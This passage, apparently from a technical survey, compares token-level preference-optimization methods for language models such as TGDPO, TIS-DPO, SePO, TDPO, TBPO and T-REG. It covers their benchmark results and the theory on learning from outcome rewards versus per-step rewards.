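A positive weight below 1 slows the rise in a bad token's probability in a preferred response but can't reverse it, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that the token will gradually become less likely. If a preferred answer to the Moon landing question contained "59", TGDPO would still raise its probability, only more slowly than DPO does.

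The derivation also drops the counterpart of DPO's $\beta \log Z(x)$, which no longer cancels between the two responses when the weights are unequal. The researchers drop it because it doesn't depend on the model being trained, and they prove that doing so preserves the direction of improvement. This is true for each record taken separately, but across a whole dataset the term also affects how strongly each record influences training. When judges disagree, the loss without this term can have a different optimum.

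TIS-DPO, which Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced, estimates the weights by contrasting two models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. In its most successful version, $\pi^+$ is a DPO model, and $\pi^-$ is a DPO model trained with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The weight is

$$w_t = \exp\left(\mu \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)},\, L,\, U\right)\right)$$

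with $\mu = 1$ for preferred responses and $\mu = -1$ for rejected ones. The clamp keeps the log-ratio between $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$. A token's weight can therefore reach 4.48 in a preferred response but only 1.65 in a rejected one, so the method can emphasize good tokens more strongly than bad ones.

Liu and colleagues justify the weights through importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to represent another. They argue that the ideal dataset would have the same expected reward at every token, and they reweight the real data to approximate it. This correction divides the advantage by $w_t$ but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by $w_t$, so $w_t$ multiplies the log-ratio in the loss. They support their choice of ideal dataset with a bound on how often a preferred response has a lower average token reward than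 the rejected one. The bound gets looser as token rewards vary more, but this doesn't show that such errors become more common.

### The Moon landing pair under three losses

Suppose an earlier DPO run changed the log-probability of "59" by −1.5, "69" by 0.5, and the shared token "19" by 0.1. It left "Neil" unchanged in both responses. For TGDPO, let $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$. For simplicity, suppose TIS-DPO's log-ratios are the same four numbers.

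At the first training step, the model equals the reference model and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. DPO therefore pushes every token's log-probability up or down with a strength of 0.05, and the other losses multiply this by the token's weight:

| Token | Earlier log-ratio | DPO | TGDPO | TIS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "19", in both responses | 0.1 | 0 | +0.002 | +0.010 |
| "69", preferred | 0.5 | +0.050 | +0.055 | +0.082 |
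| "Neil", preferred | 0 | +0.050 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| "59", rejected | −1.5 | −0.050 | −0.065 | −0.082 |
| "Neil", rejected | 0 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

Both weighted losses penalize "59" more heavily, but they penalize "Neil" in the rejected response exactly as much as DPO does. A token avoids the penalty only if the earlier run gave it a clearly positive reward.

The probability of the shared "19" also changes, although this comparison contains no information about it. Because the weights are unequal, the upward and downward updates to it no longer cancel, and it moves in the same direction as in the earlier run. The weights therefore carry over what the earlier model learned from other records, including its mistakes. If that model wrongly penalized a harmless phrase, the second run will tend to penalize it more.

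### Results for TGDPO and TIS-DPO

Zhu and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts. Each model wrote five responses to a prompt, and a reward model (ArmoRM or PairRM) picked the best and the worst as a pair. The table gives win rates for DPO, then TGDPO:

| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 43.9 | 30.4 / 34.3 | 37.5 / 41.9 |
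| Llama3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 42.5 | 36.2 / 40.5 | 46.3 / 45.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 35.8 | 23.2 / 25.4 | 29.4 / 36.9 |
| Gemma2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 43.0 | 26.4 / 30.7 | 43.1 / 46.9 |

TGDPO's largest gains are 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, 4.3 on Arena-Hard and 7.5 on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions. Its typical gain on AlpacaEval 2 is closer to 2 points, and it scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench in one of the four settings.

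TGDPO was also more stable. When Zhu and colleagues trained each method until its loss stopped falling, DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped from 41.7% to 30.7% and SimPO's from 39.8% to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

It isn't clear that accurate token rewards produced these gains. Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models, one much weaker than the other (34.8% against 41.7%). TGDPO reached almost the same result with both, 42.8% and 43.9%. They present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the quality of the token rewards matters little. The weights may also have barely differed from 1. The 43.9% run appears to combine $\alpha = 0.5$ with rewards from a DPO model trained at $\beta = 0.01$. If the formula was applied as written, a token whose probability changed tenfold would get a weight only about 1% away from 1. That difference seems too small to explain such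 different behavior at convergence, so other training settings may have contributed.

The TIS-DPO experiments isolate the effect of the weights more directly. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, and used another model to judge whether its responses to harmful requests were safe. With TIS-DPO, 96.7% of responses were safe, compared with 74.4% for DPO. Setting all of TIS-DPO's weights to 1 lowered this to 74.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the estimated weights. Helpfulness scores barely changed, at 8.0 against 7.9.

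Random weights gave only 21%, but the range they were drawn from may explain part of that low score. Liu and colleagues drew them from between $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$, so about a quarter would be negative and train tokens in the wrong direction. Shuffling each response's estimated weights among its own tokens would be a fairer test of how much correct weights matter.

They also report that the reward of preferred responses rose during training on Reddit summaries, whereas under DPO it fell. But they measured the weighted reward, which emphasizes tokens with larger weights, so it can rise even if the preferred response as a whole becomes less likely.

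### Training on selected tokens

SePO, the method in *Selective Preference Optimization*, gives most tokens a weight of zero. Yang and colleagues train a small DPO model and compute each token's log-ratio under it. They then keep the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. A larger model trains on these alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SePO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\gamma}{n_w}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{kept in } y_w}\log\pi(y^w_t \mid s^w_t) - \frac{\gamma}{n_l}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{kept in } y_l}\log\pi(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)\right)$$

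Here $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of tokens kept and $\gamma$ is a scale. The loss uses no reference model, and dividing by the number of tokens removes the direct advantage of length. Unlike a positive weight, selecting tokens can stop training from reinforcing an error in a preferred response.

On AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for length, SePO beat both DPO and SimPO on all five models tested. LLaMA2-Chat-7B reached 14.4% with SePO, compared with 7.8% with DPO and 13.6% with SimPO. LLaMA2-Chat-13B reached 17.5% with SePO, 13.7% with DPO and 16.4% with SimPO.

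Token selection probably explains little of SePO's lead over DPO. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens used in training, the 7B model's win rate rose from 8.4% with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half, then stayed at about 14.7% as the share approached 90%. The lead seems to come mainly from what SePO's loss has in common with SimPO's, which also averages over tokens and has no reference model.

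This experiment supports the weaker claim that many tokens are unnecessary, but it also shows that poor selection can do harm. With a selector trained on less than 40% of the data, TinyLLaMA did worse than with no preference training at all. The threshold was 50% for the 7B model and 70% for the 13B model. Larger selectors also worked better. A selector with 1.4 billion parameters gave Pythia-6.9B a win rate about 9 points higher than one with 70 million.

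Selecting tokens may help more when the data are poor. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on HH-RLHF, whose responses are weaker than the model's own. DPO lowered its Arena-Hard score from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. SePO did worse in mathematics and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning the model is supposed to learn.

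### A divergence term for each token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, don't estimate which tokens matter. Their method, TDPO, adds to each token's log-ratio reward a term for how far the trained model has moved from the reference model in that state. A token then scores

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

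and the loss is the usual $-\log\sigma$ of the difference between the two responses' total scores. Because the reference model's average log-ratio reward in a state is minus this second term, adding the term measures each token against the average alternative there.

TDPO's derivation resembles the soft-Q derivation of DPO, but it computes each token's value assuming the reference model writes the rest, rather than the best model. In the two-token example, the reference model follows a first A with a second A only half the time, so the first A is worth 1. With perfect comparisons, TDPO's loss leads to a model that picks A first 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the best model under the usual objective. TDPO and DPO therefore lead to slightly different models, even with unlimited data.

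Zeng and colleagues noticed that this loss also encourages the model to drift from the reference model along preferred responses. A second version, TDPO₂, blocks that effect. With $D_w$ and $D_l$ for the sums of the KL divergences over the preferred and rejected responses, and $u$ for the difference in total log-ratio reward that DPO uses, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO_2}} = -\log\sigma\Big(u - \alpha\beta\big(D_l - \mathrm{sg}(D_w)\big)\Big)$$

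where "sg" means that training treats the quantity as a constant. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, since larger values made the reward harder to optimize.

The experiments mainly tested how well TDPO balances alignment and diversity. When GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive movie reviews, both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward than DPO at the same divergence from the reference model. On HH-RLHF dialogues with Pythia-2.8B, TDPO₂ reached 67.3% accuracy and an output entropy of 4.9, compared with 59.4% and 3.2 for DPO.

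Later studies found little or no benefit on newer models. Zhu and colleagues obtained results very close to DPO's. Liu and colleagues included a similar divergence term in TIS-DPO, and removing it lowered the share of safe responses only from 96.7% to 95.3%.

### A preference between next tokens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that TDPO and TIS-DPO still apply the Bradley-Terry model to whole responses and merely spread the result over tokens. Their method, TBPO, assumes a separate preference at every position:

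$$p_t = \sigma\big(S(s^w_t, y^w_t) - S(s^l_t, y^l_t)\big)$$

This is the probability that token $t$ of the preferred response beats token $t$ of the rejected one. The score $S$ is the token's Q-value under the reference model in one version, TBPO-Q, and its advantage in the other, TBPO-A. For TBPO-Q, the best model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi^*(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)}\left(\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{Z(s^l_t)}{Z(s^w_t)}$$

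Training fits the model's ratio to the ratio implied by the data. The loss measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. Different convex functions give different losses, including a logistic loss like DPO's.

The last factor corrects for the two tokens usually following different text. Nguyen and colleagues estimate $\log Z$ with a small network on top of the language model. In the Moon landing pair, the text containing "1959" already has a lower value, so this correction could account for the preference without making "Neil" less likely. TBPO-A replaces $Z$ with KL divergences, which measure how far the best model departs from the reference model in each state. They don't measure whether one prefix is already worse, so TBPO-A probably lacks this benefit.

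The comparisons don't contain preferences between tokens, so TBPO applies the verdict on the whole response to each position. This is only roughly consistent with the usual assumption about judges. In the two-token example, responses starting with A beat responses starting with B 88% of the time if the second token is also A, and 50% if it is B. If both continuations are equally common, responses starting with A win 69% of these comparisons, while TBPO's formula predicts 73%. The difference is small here, but it means the proof that TBPO finds the best token-level model depends on a new assumption about preferences.

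Nguyen and colleagues report that their method gives better alignment, more stable training and more diverse output than both whole-response and token-level methods. Their tests cover instruction following, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summarization.

### Token signals from contrasting prompts

A model can also judge its own tokens when a prompt describes what good and bad responses look like. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, show the reference model a question and an answer and ask for a similar but better answer. A second prompt asks for a worse one, meaning less helpful, correct, coherent and concise. They then measure how likely each token of the original answer is under the two prompts. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are these probabilities, the token's reward is

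$$\hat r_t = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-} - \frac{1}{2}$$

For example, if the model would write "59" with probability 0.1 when improving the answer and 0.4 when making it worse, the token's reward is −0.3. The calculation requires two passes through the model for each answer and no further training.

Zhou and colleagues keep the DPO loss and add a second term for both responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, c \sum_{t}\beta\,\hat r_t\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

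The factor $c$ is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The same factor scales DPO's update, so each token's update is DPO's multiplied by $1 + \alpha\hat r_t$ in the preferred response and $1 - \alpha\hat r_t$ in the rejected one. TGDPO uses the same weights, but its reward comes from an earlier DPO run instead of from prompts.

The rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, so no token's update changes by more than 25%. The method still trains on all tokens, although they describe it as focusing exclusively on high-reward ones.

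With Llama-3-8B, T-REG outperformed DPO by 3.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.4 points on Arena-Hard. With Gemma-2-9B, the gains were 1.4 and 1.6 points. Adding the term to SimPO improved scores by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

In the same study, Zhou and colleagues replaced the prompted rewards with DPO log-ratios on Llama-3-8B and kept the rest of the loss unchanged. The gain over DPO fell from 3.8 to 2.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 4.4 to 1.0 on Arena-Hard. This suggests that the prompts add information that the preference comparisons alone don't provide.

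Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their prompted version of TIS-DPO uses instructions such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". With Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, it gave 80.1% safe responses, slightly fewer than DPO's 81.2%, while contrasting DPO models gave 98.7%. Prompting worked better on responses the language model had written itself, but still gave only 68.3% against 81.3%. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement, since T-REG's prompts include the answer and ask for a revision. The tasks also differ, as Liu and colleagues measured safety and the T-REG study measured general instruction following.

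The methods can be grouped by where their token signal comes from:

| Method | Token signal | Source besides the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Divergence from the reference model | None |
| SePO | Log-ratios of a small DPO model | None |
| TGDPO | Log-ratios of an earlier DPO model | None |
| TIS-DPO, trained versions | Two models trained on the same data | None |
| TBPO | The response's verdict at each position | None |
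| TIS-DPO, prompted version | Contrasting instructions | The prompted model's knowledge |
| T-REG | Requests for better and worse revisions | The prompted model's knowledge |

All of them also depend on a starting model that has learned a lot in pretraining. The prompted methods differ in having that model describe what a better answer would look like.

### Length, tuning and common baselines

Automatic judges tend to favor long answers, so some of these gains could come from length. The results for SePO and T-REG include a correction for length, which reduced T-REG's gain with Llama-3-8B from 5.1 points to 3.8. TGDPO's results on AlpacaEval 2 are win rates without this correction, and the main comparisons for TDPO and TIS-DPO don't correct for length either.

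Tuning is harder to rule out. Zhu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using pairs that ArmoRM chose from five of the model's own responses. DPO raised the plain AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 30.6% to 40.8% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and from 25.3% to 46.0% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The scores before training differ by 5 points, so the evaluations can't have been identical. DPO's gain was also twice as large in Zhou and colleagues' study, while TGDPO's lead over DPO in this setting was only 1.7 points.

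The broadest comparison on equal terms comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained several methods on the same models and data. They used settings from an earlier extensive search for DPO and SimPO, and tuned the other methods within their recommended ranges. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and plain win rates for Arena-Hard. It also includes RTO, which uses DPO token rewards in reinforcement learning:

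| Method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 | 68.9 | 58.6 |
| TDPO | 45.4 | 29.1 | 66.5 | 46.7 |
| TDPO₂ | 43.2 | 34.0 | 64.3 | 55.7 |
| SePO | 48.5 | 33.1 | – | – |
| RTO | 49.2 | 37.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 |
| T-REG with DPO | 50.8 | 40.3 | 70.3 | 60.2 |
| SimPO | 52.5 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
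| T-REG with SimPO | 53.8 | 34.4 | 74.5 | 64.2 |

In a comparison run by the T-REG team, both versions of TDPO did worse than DPO in every column. SePO had beaten SimPO in its own paper, but here it trailed SimPO by 4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tied with it on Arena-Hard. On Gemma-2-9B, SePO's output degenerated despite extensive tuning. However, the T-REG team had more reason to make its own method work and more experience with it, and the comparison doesn't include TIS-DPO, TGDPO or TBPO.

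The choice of underlying loss often mattered more than the token signal. SimPO treats all tokens in a response alike, yet switching to it from DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.5 points on Llama-3-8B and 4.6 on Gemma-2-9B. Adding T-REG to DPO raised the win rate by 3.8 and 1.4 points, respectively. Token weighting clearly did better only on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B, because switching to SimPO lowered the score there. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they started from a model without earlier preference training. SimPO won 16.4% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, and TGDPO with DPO token rewards won 12.8%. TGDPO won 26.9% when its token rewards came from a SimPO model instead.

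## What theory says about the gap with per-step rewards

Token rewards computed from comparisons have improved some training runs, but often by no more than changing the loss function would have. Theorists have studied how many more samples a learner needs when it gets one judgment per response instead of the true reward at every step. Their answers range from slightly more to exponentially more, depending largely on whether different responses pass through the same states. In text generation, responses share no states after they diverge.

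### No new evidence about the judge

A recovered token reward is calculated from the preference records, the pretrained and reference models, and some random numbers. Anyone who has these inputs can repeat the calculation, so the result gives them no further evidence about the judge's true reward. This follows from the data processing principle, which Emadi (2026) summarizes in *The Critical Horizon*: processing can destroy information but never create it.

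Each record contains little evidence, because a verdict has two possible results and so carries at most one bit. If the rewards of two responses differ by 1, the judge is inconsistent enough that the verdict carries only about 0.16 bits about which one is better. A person who marks "59" as wrong adds information that the records lack.

Recovered rewards can still make optimization easier, for example by giving PPO's critic values that are easier to learn. This seems to be the main reason for RTO's gain.

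A method may also build in an assumption that happens to be right, such as that similar phrases deserve similar rewards. Sequence-level comparisons can test this assumption only through its effect on each sequence's total reward.

Pretraining provides outside knowledge. A language model trained on articles about Apollo 11 gives "1969" a high probability before it sees any preferences, and T-REG uses that knowledge directly through its prompts. Although this is evidence about the Moon landing rather than the judge, it helps if the judge favors accurate responses. New verdicts, such as PRIME's answer checks on new responses, also help.

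### The tree argument for token rewards

Zhong and colleagues support RTO with Proposition 3.2, in which a learner given token rewards needs vastly fewer samples than one given only the reward for the whole response. A strong language model $\pi^*$, such as GPT-4, scores responses of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$ tokens. A response's reward is $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$ and a token's reward is $\log \pi^*(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})$, so the token rewards add up to the response's reward. The learner submits one response at a time and receives either the total or all the token rewards. It must find the most likely response under $\pi^*$.

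Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, responses are $H$ tokens long, and at least one response has a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more. According to the proposition, the learner needs $A^H$ samples with response rewards but only $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ with token rewards. With a two-token vocabulary, 20-token responses and $\xi = 3$, it needs 1,048,576 samples with response rewards and 16 with token rewards.

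The proof arranges all prefixes in a tree, with the prompt at the root and $A$ branches at every node. The token rewards on the path to a node add up to the log-probability of its prefix. Extending a prefix can't raise its probability, so once that probability falls below $A^{-\xi}$, no continuation can be the best response. With token rewards, a single sample shows where the probability fell and rules out the whole branch below that point. A low total for a complete response doesn't show where the probability fell, so it rules out only that response.

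The proof seems to undercount the branches. At any one depth, at most $A^{\xi}$ prefixes can have probability $A^{-\xi}$ or more, and each has $A$ continuations. Over $H$ depths, the number of branches to rule out can approach $H A^{\xi+1}$. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and $\pi^*$ gives one ten-token response a probability of 1. Then $\xi$ is 0 and the formula gives two samples, but a learner needs ten if the first error in its guesses comes at the first token, then at the second, and so on. The advantage over $A^H$ is still exponential after this correction.

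The proposition's sample counts are also far from practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a best response that has a probability of one in ten billion, $\xi$ is 2 and the formula gives $10^{15}$ samples. The proposition describes a learner that, unlike a pretrained model, starts with no idea which responses are good and can't generalize from one response to another.

More importantly, the token rewards in the proposition are the true ones, because they come from $\pi^*$, the model that defines the preferences. The learner therefore gets $H$ measurements of the judge with every response. Anyone with the DPO and reference models can compute RTO's actual token rewards without consulting the judge. These rewards may speed up the search for responses that the DPO model favors, but they can't show whether the judge would agree. The proposition compares two kinds of feedback, though Zhong and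 colleagues present it as a reason to prefer the token-level decision process to the one-action view. Adopting the token-level view doesn't add to the feedback someone has collected.

Their Theorem 4.2 does cover rewards learned from comparisons. It assumes that each token's reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. The learner estimates the weights from preferences, lowers the rewards of tokens whose features the data cover poorly, and then finds the best model for these adjusted rewards. With good coverage, the loss relative to the true best model typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons.

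The theorem's bound depends largely on the features. If one feature marks wrong dates, a few thousand comparisons could determine how much judges dislike them. But if every token in every state has its own feature, as in the earlier two-token example, some combinations of weights never affect a comparison, and the bound doesn't shrink with more data. The theorem also doesn't compare token-level rewards with response-level ones. Adding up the features over a response gives a response-level reward with the same weights, so a learner that ignored the tokens would estimate the same weights.

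### Fitting step rewards to totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the main theoretical argument that totals are nearly as good as step rewards. They start with numeric totals instead of preferences. The learner has $n$ past episodes, each with its states, its actions and the total reward $R_i$. It chooses the step reward function whose sums best match the totals:

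$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i\Big)^2$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true total of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average total under the fitted rewards. Theorem 1 bounds the difference, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

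Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures state-action coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes the action in that state to how often the data contain that pair.

Suppose a machine has 20 stages in a fixed order with two buttons at each stage, and the data come from pressing buttons at random. A policy that always presses the left button does so with probability 1 at each stage, compared with 1/2 in the data, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 2. But only one episode in $2^{20}$, or about a million, consists entirely of left presses, so the ratio for whole episodes, called trajectory coverage, is $2^{20}$. Earlier analyses of learning from totals generally used trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues show that $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is enough, with an extra polynomial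 factor in the number of steps.

The fitted rewards can therefore replace the missing ones. The learner fits $\hat r$ on half of the episodes, uses it to label every step in the other half, and runs any algorithm for stored data with per-step rewards. The final policy loses at most that algorithm's error plus an error of the size above, with coverage measured over all the policies the algorithm might choose. In an appendix, the researchers adapt a more cautious algorithm that only needs the data to cover the best policy.

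The theorem bounds the error in a policy's average total reward. It doesn't require the fitted step rewards to be correct, because rewards that differ only by shaping have the same totals, up to a constant. It therefore supports using recovered rewards to find a good policy, but not to identify which step went wrong.

### Why errors cannot stay hidden

Totals suffice, which may seem surprising because the regression could overestimate an early reward and underestimate a later one, so that the errors cancel in every observed episode. A new policy might then combine the overestimated beginning with a different ending and earn far less than predicted.

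The proof rules this out with a change-of-measure lemma. Let $f(\tau)$ be the total error of the fitted rewards over an episode $\tau$. Up to logarithmic factors, the average of $f(\tau)^2$ under a new policy is at most about $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times its average in the data. The key is that in a Markov process, what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the process got there. The errors before and after a state therefore vary independently once we know the state:

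$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(\tau) \mid s_h\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\text{error before } s_h \mid s_h\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\text{error after } s_h \mid s_h\big)$$

Suppose two routes lead into a state, with errors of +1 and −1, and two lead out, with errors of −1 and +1. The errors cancel in two of the four combinations, but the totals for the other two are wrong by 2 and −2. The data contain all four combinations, so the regression would penalize these errors. If the totals are accurate, the error on the way into any frequently visited state must therefore be almost the same for every route.

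States where this fails must be rare in the data. The new policy can visit them at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times as often as they appear in the data, so it rarely visits them either. In all other states, the policy can switch from one route to another and the cancellation still holds.

### Coverage in text generation

In text generation, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so two different histories never reach the same state. As Jia and colleagues note in their analysis of DPO, this means that state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage for token-level language models, because the last state contains the whole response. They suggest that their improvement matters in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

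In the machine example, we could redefine the state to include every earlier button press. The machine itself would be the same, but the last state would identify the whole episode, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ would rise from 2 to about a million.

The KL penalty gives language models some protection. If total rewards lie between 0 and $V$, the best model can make a response at most $e^{V/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does, however long the response is. With $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is about 22,000 for a reward range of 1, but about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for a range of 5.

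Because of this caveat, the theorem gives little support for treating the two kinds of feedback as interchangeable in training language models. The caveat doesn't show that step rewards would do better in text, since standard guarantees for learning from true step rewards also depend on state-action coverage and become equally weak.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, where the error bound gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$. Raising the reward range $V$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee by about 27,000. The exponential comes from the flat ends of the logistic function. When two responses differ by 9 points, the judge picks the better one 99.988% of the time, and when they differ by 10, 99.995% of the time. Telling these cases apart takes a huge number of comparisons. The researchers regard the exponential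 dependence as a basic property of the Bradley-Terry model, not a weakness of their proof. The dependence is less serious if most comparisons are between responses of similar quality.

### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

A different way to obtain step rewards is to continue a partial response many times and check how the continuations turn out. This estimates the Q-value or advantage of a step under whatever policy $\mu$ writes the continuations. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy, even a bad one, works as a step reward. If $A^\mu$ is the advantage under $\mu$, then for every policy $\pi$

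$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h} A^\mu(s_h, a_h)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is a constant, the policy with the highest total advantage is also the one with the highest true reward. Q-values don't have this property. In their counterexample, an agent first enters one of two rooms, which earns nothing. In room b its two actions earn 1 and 0, and in room c they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The policy $\mu$ enters room b and would take the worse action in either room. The table gives the totals for an agent that takes the better action in each room:

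| Room | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of Q-values enters room c and loses a third of a point. The Q-value for entering room c already includes the 1/2 that $\mu$ would earn there, and the next Q-value counts the reward in that room again. The advantage subtracts what $\mu$ was expected to earn, so summing advantages doesn't count the same reward twice.

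The agent does have to add up the advantages across steps. If it looked only at the first step, it would see 0 for room b and 1/2 for room c, and choose wrongly. The log-ratio reward of an ideal DPO model does not have this problem because it is the advantage of the best model, not of an arbitrary one.

The identity holds for text as for any other decision process. It is most useful in mathematics and coding, where a program can check each continuation. These checks provide new evidence about the true reward, unlike rewards computed from old comparisons. The error bound for estimated advantages still depends on coverage, and estimating an advantage well at every token could require very many continuations.

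### An exponential gap with two steps

The results for stored data don't cover learners that choose their own episodes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They find that learning from each episode's total reward is almost as good as learning from per-step rewards under one condition, and exponentially worse without it.

The condition is low coverability. This is the smallest coverage coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve against every policy the learner might consider. Under standard assumptions about the candidate functions, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best using about

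$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the coverability and $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is within a factor of about $H$ of the number that a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. A version for preferences has a similar guarantee, with a constant that depends on how sharply judges distinguish between rewards.

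They also have a simpler algorithm for settings with deterministic transitions, such as text generation. It fits only a value function and computes the total reward from it by summing, over steps, the Q-value minus the value of the next state. This resembles the inverted Bellman equation behind DPO's token rewards. A guarantee of this kind is useful only if coverability is small. For the 20-stage machine, coverability is 2. If the state records all earlier presses and the learner may consider any policy, it is $2^{20}$, and with a language model's vocabulary it is far larger. Restricting the set of policies can lower coverability.

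The learner must also fit rewards and values jointly. Chen and colleagues give an example in which fitting the rewards first leads it into a trap. There are two steps, and only the action at the second step affects the reward:

| Reward function | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Alternative | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has only tried action 2, both functions predict the observed total of 0.39. The learner may settle on the alternative, which makes action 2 look best, and in the worst case it never tries action 1. RTO also fits its rewards before training the policy. Fixing this would take more than a different algorithm, because someone would have to judge the new responses.

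The exponential gap appears in an even simpler problem. The learner chooses one of many directions in $d$-dimensional space, and one of them, $v$, is the hidden target. The first reward rises with the similarity $\langle a, v\rangle$ between the choice $a$ and the target, and has a bonus for choosing the target itself. The second reward falls with the same similarity:

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 + \langle a,v\rangle + \max(\langle a,v\rangle - b,\, 0)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big]$$

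In the total, the similarity cancels and only the bonus remains. With $b = 2/3$, the rewards are:

| Similarity to target | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 (the target) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

The available directions are far enough apart that only the target earns the bonus. With step rewards, a learner can tell whether it is getting closer to the target, and needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If it sees only totals, every wrong direction gives the same average result, so it has to try them one by one. The number of directions grows exponentially with $d$ and can exceed 600 million for $d = 100$.

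The informative part of the step rewards is exactly a shaping term, so methods that infer token rewards from totals or comparisons cannot recover it. In this problem, comparisons between wrong choices would give a DPO model no signal for ranking them, and its token rewards would be zero apart from noise.

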